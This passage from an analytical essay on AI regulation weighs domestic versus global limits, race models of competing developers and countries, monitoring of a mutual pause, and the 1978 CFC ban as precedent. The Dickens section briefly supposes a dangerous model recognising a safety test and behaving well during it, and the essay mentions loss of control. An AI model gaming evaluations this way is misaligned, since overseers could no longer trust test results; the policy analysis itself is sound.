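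That example is well below the frontier. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 70 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, one-sixteenth of the American threshold. A developer at the threshold needs 30,000 chips for six weeks, as calculated earlier, which would be harder to conceal. Koonin's argument is stronger if small models become dangerous.

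He also doubts that countries would comply with a limit on AI. Governments have signed climate agreements and then ignored them once compliance became expensive, and he expects the temptation to cheat to be greater with AI because it offers military power as well as wealth. Democracies would comply visibly, but the authoritarian states that worry him most could ignore the rules in secret, so the limit would restrain their rivals instead.

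Abiri replies that China already regulates AI, sometimes heavily. Baidu waited about six months to release its ERNIE chatbot while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Beijing evidently accepts some delay for its own purposes. But this is weak evidence that it would slow its developers to reduce extinction risk, because the assessments also cover political content and, according to Abiri, most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

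Koonin's remaining objection is political. Limits on nuclear weapons deprived most countries of little that their citizens wanted, whereas limits on AI could delay better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug discovery. He doubts that any government could resist the doctors, farmers and businesses who would want those limits lifted. He thinks public hostility to AI in the United States wouldn't help governments much, because it concerns energy use, bias and surveillance more than the pace of frontier research.

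He also questions a proposal to supervise AI companies as governments supervise banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it can't easily escape its supervisor. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model's weights. If it published them, the rule would have helped every other developer catch up.

Yet Koonin would still require American developers to record their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to show these records to a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body demand fixes. This is close to what California and New York now require, and in one respect stronger. He mainly disagrees with pacing, because he thinks that slowing Western developers without slowing others equally only gives up Western leadership, which he values because democratic countries can hold their companies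 to account. The AI Futures Project would answer that American restraint also slows China by leaving it less to copy. An American lead might well reduce the risk that a hostile government misuses AI, but a model that nobody can control is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from.

### Evasion, withdrawal and fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in more detail why one country's rules might fail to bind others. They model regulation as a game in which the players take turns and anticipate one another's moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. A company then complies or evades, the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion, and the company can then leave the market.

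Whether a company complies with a foreign rule depends partly on whether it expects the rule to be enforced. In the earlier example, complying with the EU's rule costs an American developer $50 million a year. Suppose that if the developer evades the rule and the EU enforces it, the developer pays an $80 million fine and then has to comply anyway, for a total of $130 million. It expects to save money by evading if it thinks the chance of enforcement is below 50/130, or about 38 percent. Another government could push the chance below that level without changing the rule, for instance by threatening tariffs if the EU fined American companies.

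Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results when many governments and companies are involved: separate national rules that companies can tolerate, agreed common rules, a Brussels Effect, or rules so fragmented that companies must build different products for different countries. They consider a Brussels Effect on AI unlikely in the near future, because governments regard AI as too important to their security and economies to accept foreign rules. Meta and Apple have responded to European law by delaying or withholding some AI models in Europe. President Trump's 2025 order against AI safety requirements encouraged companies to move to the United States and made strict rules harder for other countries to keep.

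In a summary of their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to pursue their own policies on matters such as training data and computing power, and to cooperate selectively where it benefits them. The article suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs to cooperate. They also warn that companies could persuade all governments to regulate lightly, leaving them with the same rules.

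A supporter of early rules can accept much of this. Siegmann and Anderljung never expected EU rules to spread everywhere, and a club that included every country with a frontier developer would be enough. Fragmentation also makes models more expensive to develop, and people who want to slow development might welcome that. But a club without China would not resolve the main worry, and the authors give no probabilities for their four outcomes.

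### Only a global limit is enough

Some advocates of an international limit argue that domestic success would not be enough. Even if a company learned how to align an AI (make it pursue the goals its developers intend) and then built a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), another company could still build an unsafe one. Safety would therefore depend on permanently preventing everyone from doing so.

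The first safe superintelligence could stop others from building unsafe AI, for example by disabling the world's advanced chips. Researchers call this a pivotal act, but AI companies don't appear to be planning one. Safe AIs might instead protect people from unsafe ones, if defence is easier than attack. If neither works, governments have to control who can build dangerous AI. And if they can keep it from everyone except a few trusted companies, they could keep it from those companies too. On this argument, people who want to prevent extinction should prioritise global regulation over alignment research. An aligned AI could still help governments find illegal projects, but governments would need the legal power to stop those projects.

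Suppose, hypothetically, that four developers each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a domestic rule removes the risk from three of them. Without the rule, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about three and a half years. With it, reaching that point takes about thirteen and a half years, a delay of a decade. If each developer's chance were 50 percent a year, the delay would be only nine months. Domestic rules therefore look least useful to people who think any single uncontrolled developer would probably cause a disaster. In both cases, the cumulative risk keeps growing until someone restrains the last developer.

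Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, holds a milder version of this view. He wants an international ban on superintelligence until its developers can prove it safe. He welcomes weaker laws in the meantime but considers strong ones far more valuable. In his view, public test results and whistleblower protections might expose frightening behaviour in time for governments to react, and a body that sets safety standards could later oversee stricter rules. He does not object to supporting laws like California's and New York's, since no stronger bill was competing with them.

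Dickens expects these laws to do little directly. A model clever enough to kill everyone could recognise a safety test and behave well during it. A company obliged to follow its published safety framework might publish a weaker one, and incident reports help only if a revealing incident happens before the fatal one. Campaigning for weak laws can also take time away from campaigning for strong ones, and legislators who have passed a weak law may feel they have done enough. He considers the evidence inconclusive on whether weak laws lead to strong ones.

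He is more enthusiastic about American limits on chip exports, which slow foreign developers and may make it easier to agree on a pause. He finds it implausible that the limits would do harm by encouraging other countries to make their own chips. Abiri disagrees and says Chinese companies responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power and speeding up their own research.

An international ban on frontier AI development would be hard to get. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think a treaty imposing one has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and they also consider it a bad idea. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, was to meet again. A ban would also need domestic laws and regulators in each country, since a treaty normally binds governments and leaves them to control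 their own companies. Countries that already measured and audited their developers could apply a ban sooner. Advocates of a ban therefore have a reason to support early domestic rules, as long as those rules build the institutions a ban would need.

### Capacity before restriction

Winter and Bullock argue that democratic governments should build those institutions immediately but hold back on restrictive rules. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or what the best response will be. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to acquire the necessary skills.

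Winter and Bullock reject a purely hands-off policy, since hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. But they think governments predict technology badly and struggle to undo their mistakes. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

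They would begin by requiring companies to publish some information and report more sensitive details to the government, and would add audits later. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for government experts. The "radical" part is the budget, because they think a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to advanced AI justifies funding a measure even if there is a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

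Winter and Bullock's approach also affects the dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. They opposed the ban because it would have removed state rules without replacing them. They would prefer a single national law, but only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, so they want states to remain free to act until Congress decides what should replace state rules.

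The choice between restricting now and waiting can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance that the next generation of AI is catastrophically dangerous, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of restricting it needlessly. Let e be the share of the loss that a domestic restriction would prevent, and r the chance that the danger becomes clear in time to act. If a later restriction would work as well as an early one, waiting is better when

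p × e × (1 − r) × L < (1 − p) × C

Waiting is better when the expected loss from acting too late is smaller than the expected cost of acting for no reason. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and a domestic restriction would cost 10. The expected cost of acting for no reason is then 8, which is 80 percent of 10. If the restriction would prevent the whole loss, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning exceeds 96 percent. If foreign developers would probably cause the catastrophe anyway, and the restriction would prevent only 5 percent of the loss, that chance only has to exceed 20 percent.

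Winter and Bullock give a similar reason for resisting the argument that even a small risk of extinction outweighs any benefit of AI. They doubt that restraint in democracies would lower the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would keep developing AI. They add that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The same inequality shows why their proposals could appeal to people who want early restrictions. More testing and reporting would raise r, and better-trained officials would make a later rule more effective than an early one.

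Testing gives a government little practice in setting a limit, resisting companies' appeals or punishing a violation, unlike the trial of moderate pacing that the AI Futures Project supports. Winter and Bullock assume that regulators need years to prepare and that transformative AI may be close. If so, the evidence regulators are waiting for could arrive too late to use. Winter and Bullock support if-then rules, which would reduce this delay by taking effect automatically once a model shows a specified ability. But someone must choose that ability in advance and be able to detect it, which requires some of the prediction that Winter and Bullock distrust.

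Other critics fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They leave new emergency powers out of their proposals because these could be abused, citing what they see as the American government's misuse of wartime powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. They agree with Ball that private bodies should do much of the work of governing AI, but note that his scheme needs a competent government office to license those bodies.

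### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of tyranny to accept for a lower risk of extinction. But much of it depends on four questions that evidence could help answer.

| Question | What the case for early rules needs | What its critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| How do rivals respond when one country or company holds back? | They slow down because they have less to copy, or they show restraint in return | They continue, and gain researchers, customers and influence |
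| Do rules spread and last? | Other governments copy them, and later legislatures strengthen them | Governments go their own way, and companies get the original rules weakened |
| Does development move? | Companies stay for the market, staff and computing power | Companies leave or publish their weights, or armed forces do the work instead |
| Can a government enforce a limit? | Inspectors can find large training runs and stop them | Training looks like ordinary computing, and dangerous models need less and less of it |

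The answers would affect the critics differently. If rivals usually responded to restraint with restraint, Koonin's objection to slowing the West would be much weaker, but Tabarrok could still object that governments would exempt their own military projects. If governments could not detect a forbidden training run, a worldwide ban would be even harder to enforce than a domestic one, because it would have to work in countries that wanted to cheat. Winter and Bullock's proposals would be weakened least, since better testing and more expert officials would still help a government that could not stop anyone from developing AI.

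## What race models say about one actor's restraint

Whether rivals slow down when one developer holds back depends on what each stands to gain. Race models are mathematical models of developers who gain by finishing first and share the risk that their haste creates. Economists were modelling patent races by about 1980, but research in those models endangered nobody else. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI and showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety.

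In a simple race with invented numbers, two developers each own a business worth $10 billion, and the winner also gets a $10 billion prize. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and two developers who behave alike have equal chances of winning. Each hasty developer may independently cause a catastrophe that destroys both businesses and the prize. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

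| Chance of catastrophe from each hasty developer | Both careful | Hasty, with a careful rival | Careful, with a hasty rival | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15 | 18 | 9 | 12.2 |
| 30 percent | 15 | 14 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 50 percent | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3.8 |

If each developer's haste carries a 10 percent risk, each expects to earn more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect $12.2 billion each, although they would expect $15 billion each if a common rule (one limit that binds every competitor) made them both careful. A developer that was careful on its own would cut the total risk from 19 to 10 percent, but would expect to earn $3.2 billion less. If the risk is 50 percent, each does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so they don't need a rule. At 30 percent, each does best by matching its rival, so both might rush or both might be careful.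 The effect of one developer's restraint therefore depends on how dangerous the developers think haste is.

### Why three companies race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster companies develop AI when they race than they would under a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three identical companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to research into more capable models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

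Gan measures the danger of a catastrophic failure or loss of control as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Using a capable model and training a stronger one both add to the hazard. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the hazard from both. A company that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the risk.

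The model uses these quantities:

- V is what Gan calls the value of a month: the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every company arrives one month later.
- N is the number of companies.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.
- Π is the value of the commercial prize for leading the market, and B is the value of each company's business without it.
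- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, or Π / (Π + NB).
- κ measures how much an early arrival helps a company win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by e^κ.

Suppose one company considers arriving a month earlier while its rivals keep to their plans. Its models account for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the extra speed adds V/N to the hazard it faces. Its rivals face the same extra hazard, but the company ignores their losses.

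In return, the company gains r, because its payoff comes a month sooner, and a better chance of the prize. Evenly matched companies each have a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's head start raises that chance by κ(N − 1)/N². To express this as a proportional gain, multiply it by the prize Π and divide by what the company already expects to own, which is Π/N + B. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N. The company stops accelerating when the cost of another month's speed equals the gain:

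V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for racing companies:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule on research shares, the companies speed up or slow down together. Arriving a month earlier then adds the whole of V to the hazard that each company faces. It gives nobody a head start, so the only gain is r. The rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff therefore satisfies

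V = r

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. For racing companies, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent, for a total of 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. A racing company will therefore accept another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 is enough, so companies keep delaying long after racing companies would have stopped.

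| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

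The last row describes an almost complete halt to capability research. The companies still finish, because Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have nearly 2,900 times their original compute, so even 0.06 percent of it is more than they started with. Investors might buy fewer chips for companies whose models barely improved, and the same rule would then delay those companies for much longer. The rule with a 12-month limit depends less on this assumption, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

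The rows for two and four companies support the claim that licensing only a few developers would make the race less intense. Each added competitor gives a company another rival whose prize it can take. Gan's main comparison assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's danger doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company brought its own danger, adding companies would not necessarily make them race harder, but it would still raise the total risk in the cases Gan calculates.

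Publishing research could also end the race within the model. If every company released its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each company's research would advance the others and add to a shared danger, so each company would have the same reason to slow down as under a common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and published findings help foreign rivals, which this model omits.

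### The judgements behind the numbers

Several of these inputs are unmeasured judgements by the AI Futures Project. In a worked example, the group supposed that three companies would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It judged that the chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan works out how quickly safety research reduces danger by treating the 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause, which is Gan's own interpretation.

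Gan also assumes that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. The 8.3 percent hurdle therefore shows how strongly companies would have to compete for that share to make sense to them. It isn't evidence of how strongly real companies compete.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a month of delay is worth much less, and the racing hurdle that fits the assumed research share falls to 1.7 percent. A common rule would lower the risk from 25 to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the main case. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would already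 push companies past that share.

The common rule is also based only on the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out the lives of everyone else, which would justify more caution, and the benefits of having better AI sooner, which would justify less. By Matthew Barnett's reckoning, the extra 51 months would need to lower the risk by about three percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. In both of Gan's cases, the risk falls by much more than that. But if the companies learned nothing from safety research during the delay, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and V would be negative at every research share. This is close to the critics' scenario, in which researchers waste a pause on systems too weak to learn much from.

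The model also bears on the choice between preventive rules and liability. If each company had to count all the harm its own research could do to the industry, as it might under a perfect liability rule, it would still want the prize. The three companies would then use 3.1 percent of their compute for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe would be 33 percent. If instead the prize no longer depended on speed, they would use 0.33 percent and the risk would be 12 percent. In the 25 percent case, however, making companies count the harm slows them more than removing the contest does. Liability would achieve less in practice, since a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its value.

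### When one company slows down

Unilateral restraint is a limit that one company or country accepts while its rivals remain free. Gan models it by fixing one company's research share and letting the other two choose theirs. Without restraint, all three choose 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk if all three are | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
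|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In this model, a company that almost stops development lowers the industry's risk by 18 percentage points, mainly by making its own models safer. The company accounts for a third of the original hazard, and removing nearly all of that third would lower the risk by 14 points, to about 61 percent, even if its rivals ignored it. Its influence on them is small, and their decision to slow down removes the other four points.

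When a competitor falls back, its rivals face two opposing pressures. Each has a better chance of the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with one fewer serious competitor, each month of head start shifts more of the prize, so speed is more rewarding. In Gan's example, a rival's chance of winning rises from a third to almost a half. The contest's contribution to the rival's gain from arriving a month earlier falls from 2.5 percent to about 2.3 percent, so the rival slows down a little.

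Whether rivals slow down in response to one company's restraint can depend on the size of the prize. In an even race between N companies, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each company's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is zero for two companies, three for three companies and eight for four, so a lone rival always has a reason to slow down. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of each company's existing business, exactly the threshold for three companies. In that case, slight restraint leaves the rivals' speed unchanged, and they slow down only when the restrained company falls far behind.

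Companies would also be tempted to break voluntary pledges. If all three promised to follow the slow pace of the common rule, another month of delay at that pace would lower the hazard by only 0.25 percent, and each company would gain more than that by breaking its promise. A law that bound all three would remove the temptation if it were enforced. This is the strongest support the model offers for domestic regulation, and it doesn't depend on any company setting an example.

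### Rules on safety effort

A government might require more safety research without regulating how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring companies to use 25 percent of their compute for safety research instead of 5 percent makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. The racing companies respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, which raises its share from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but it would fall to 4.1 percent if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

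The companies accelerate because the safety requirement makes delay less useful to them. When they learn faster, another month of delay removes less danger, but a head start improves their chance at the prize as much as before. Gan measures this response by supposing that safety research becomes 50 percent more productive at no cost. At the old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent. The companies instead raise their research share to 78 percent, and the risk falls only to 59 percent, so the faster race cancels about a third of the benefit.

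This probably exaggerates how easily companies could accelerate. With 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability research, they would have nothing left for customers. This is possible in the model because the companies' payoffs don't include customer revenue during the takeoff period. A real company would lose income by turning customers away and might not be able to afford such a fast race. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The effect applies to any rule that makes AI safer without limiting speed, including the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

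Laufer and colleagues use a different kind of model to show that a weak safety rule can make products less safe if it binds the wrong company. In their model, one company supplies a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The supplier chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialist then adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. Suppose that, without regulation, the supplier would bring the product's safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist would raise it to 10. A law then requires the specialist to reach at least 9. The supplier can now save money by stopping at 3, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. From that lower starting point, the specialist finds it too costly to exceed the minimum, so the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

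In Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety level backfires only when it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. It doesn't backfire if the law binds the supplier alone. Suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest without fearing that the other will do less in response. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring rules exist for a broad class of cost functions, provided the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule.

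These companies are partners in a supply chain, so the result doesn't show that restraining one frontier developer would make its competitors more reckless. It is more relevant to Koonin's preference for regulating the use of AI but not its development. Regulation is most likely to backfire when it sets a weak safety minimum for hospitals or banks and none for the developers that supply them. California and New York avoid this arrangement by placing their duties on developers, although neither state sets a minimum level of safety.

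### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep to it, so none can reward a rival's caution or punish its haste. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or public institutions, rises at a constant speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1. If the more advanced company passes the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, and the hazard grows or stays level as that company moves further above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

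A company's profit rises at a rate α as its own capability grows, and falls at a lower rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of permanent racing in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant disaster rate that would make a race from the safety threshold as costly as the real, changing hazard does. Comparing this number with two cutoffs shows which behaviour can persist:

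- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race, and neither would stick to a safe pace.
- Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and safe pacing can each persist.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can persist and permanent racing cannot.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one-half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer the safe outcome, but neither can reach it alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate what happens if a company with a small lead keeps to the safe pace until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The company earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That 1.5 percent loss is enough to make it race. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, waiting would be more profitable than racing.

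In that middle range, each company would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. A domestic rule could work partly by giving them that confidence, so it might not need severe penalties. When the hazard is lower, confidence is not enough, and only penalties would make companies hold back. Companies that think the danger is small will therefore not hold back without penalties, even if they are wrong about the danger.

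Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes cooperation easier, whereas in Gan's model it makes companies race harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises the threshold, so companies that stay at it can advance faster without danger. In Gan's model, it makes rushing less dangerous for a company. Whether spending more on safety slows a race or speeds it up therefore depends on whether companies treat a safety standard as a limit on their pace. A law could make them do so by forbidding models for which no adequate safety test exists.

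Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies can see a rival's new model only after a delay of L months, a company can secretly race for that long and build a lead equal to L(1 − g) months of full-speed progress, which is three months when L is six and g is one-half. At intermediate hazards, cooperation is possible only up to a certain length of delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. New York's quarterly reports on internal models would help less, since they go to the state and not to competitors. The race model assumes that a new system creates no danger until its release, which is doubtful for AI that a company already uses to write its next model.

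All these results depend on how much the winner gains. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, object that most models of AI development assume a winner-take-all arms race. They point out that several companies could coexist by serving different customers, and that users might reject AI they don't trust. The first point matters a lot in Gan's model. If κ were half as large, three racing companies would use 8 percent of their compute for capability research, and the risk would be 49 percent instead of 75 percent. A scandal that drove customers away might also slow a race, but Gan's model doesn't include customers.

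### From companies to countries

A government can turn restraint by one of its companies into a common rule for all of them, but not for companies under another government. To a foreign rival, a law that binds every American developer is still unilateral restraint by the United States. Countries otherwise face incentives similar to those of companies, because each country gains from a head start and may ignore the danger it creates for the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

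Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the takeoff model to a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has discovered. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower catches up after

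T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The simple formula can be used to check the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. If the lead is six months, the formula matches that estimate only if about 80 percent of China's progress comes from diffusion. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead, the two ends of the group's range. Nobody has measured the real share, and the lower it is, the less time a leader can wait.

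If the leading country imposed the slow pace that was best for three domestic companies, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months. To keep its lead until it finishes, the leader must put at least 0.85 percent of its compute into capability research. Other rules have very different effects. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe under each rule, assuming the follower races throughout.

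| The leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries continue until they finish |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| A 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 2.5% for capability research and 5% for safety throughout | 57% | 83% |
| A cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
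| A delay before using new models for research | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own development safer. When Gan models the leader alone, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But the cap slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous, so the follower has time to nearly catch up and spends longer running dangerous models. Gan's cap doesn't respond to the follower, whereas the AI Futures Project's proposed limit on risk could loosen if China sped up. The result is therefore a reason for caution about a fixed cap, but Gan didn't test the group's full plan.

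In the first column, a 12-month pause by the leading country lowers the risk from 80 to 29 percent, almost as much as a 12-month pause by both countries, which lowers it to 27 percent. One company's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what mutual restraint would. One country's pause does more because the leading country causes most of the danger in this model and its follower depends heavily on its discoveries. But the leader can't pause for longer than 12 months without giving up the lead, while a mutual pause of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7 percent.

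These figures also assume that the first country to finish makes the other harmless, for example through a pivotal act. If the follower keeps going until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The value of a domestic pause therefore depends far more on the disputed question of whether one uncontrolled developer is enough to cause a disaster than on whether the pause is unilateral or mutual.

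Even then, the leader can reduce the risk by sharing what it learns about safety. In the main case, the follower acquires safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If it also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause would be 47 percent instead of 94 percent. A domestic rule that produced useful safety methods could therefore reduce the risk from foreign developers it didn't bind, if they chose to use those methods.

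The simulations cannot show whether the follower would do so or would copy the leader's law, because the follower's research and safety work follow paths that Gan sets in advance. The only exception is that it has less to learn when the leader slows down. It never decides to reciprocate, invest more or seek access to the leader's market. The results therefore describe what restraint achieves if a foreign government does not change its policy, and they leave out most of the influence that supporters of early rules hope for.

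### Terms for a mutual pause

Gan lets both governments choose whether to pause or race in a separate model of an agreement. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes development and the other fails to respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the first row of the opening example.

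Monitoring can change that if a country restarts its own programme when it discovers cheating. The cheater then gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If the chance of discovery in time is 32 percent, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, which is the same as complying. Inspectors can therefore deter a violation without being nearly certain of finding it. But a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

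Monitoring has to improve as the pause continues. Both countries keep acquiring compute, so a secret programme could catch up with the paused leader sooner. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to find the programme, and the same chance of discovery costs more. After almost 19 months, the cost of monitoring exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. Halving that cost delays this point to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for cooperation between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

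Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. All these dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. Growing compute shortens the time available to respond even when the visible lead stays the same, and this finding doesn't depend on the payoffs.

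The threat to restart must also be believable. Greater danger makes both countries want an agreement more, but it can also make the agreement harder to enforce by weakening that threat. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. If the risk were 80 percent, as in the takeoff simulation, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause would make racing safe enough for the threat to be believable after about six months, but the agreement would become too burdensome to maintain after about ten.

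Early domestic rules might make monitoring easier, since the government would already be measuring and auditing its companies. But the other country would still have to trust those measurements, and it has little reason to believe what a regulator reports about its own country's companies.

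## What earlier technologies show about being first to regulate

Race models leave open whether one government would copy another's law, but governments have faced that choice with other technologies. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and nine years later it joined 22 other countries in signing a treaty to cut CFCs worldwide. California's limits on car exhaust, the EU's data protection law and American conditions on nuclear exports also came before similar rules elsewhere. The order of events doesn't prove that the first rule caused the later ones. Several governments can respond to the same scientific discovery, and companies may support a rule for their own reasons.

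### CFCs

Manufacturers once used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Three American agencies responded in March 1978 by banning "non-essential" CFC sprays. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols that October, factories had to stop filling cans with them in December, and shipments between states had to end the following April. Some medical, electrical and aircraft-maintenance sprays were exempt.

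The ban cost companies little because substitutes already existed. When the agencies proposed it in 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission expected it to affect between a third and a half of the aerosol cans sold in the US. Most of the others already used different propellants. Companies had also begun to switch before the ban. CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, after consumer-goods companies such as Johnson Wax publicly dropped the chemicals. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting CFC use in aerosols by about 95 percent, but companies had probably made a good part of that cut already.

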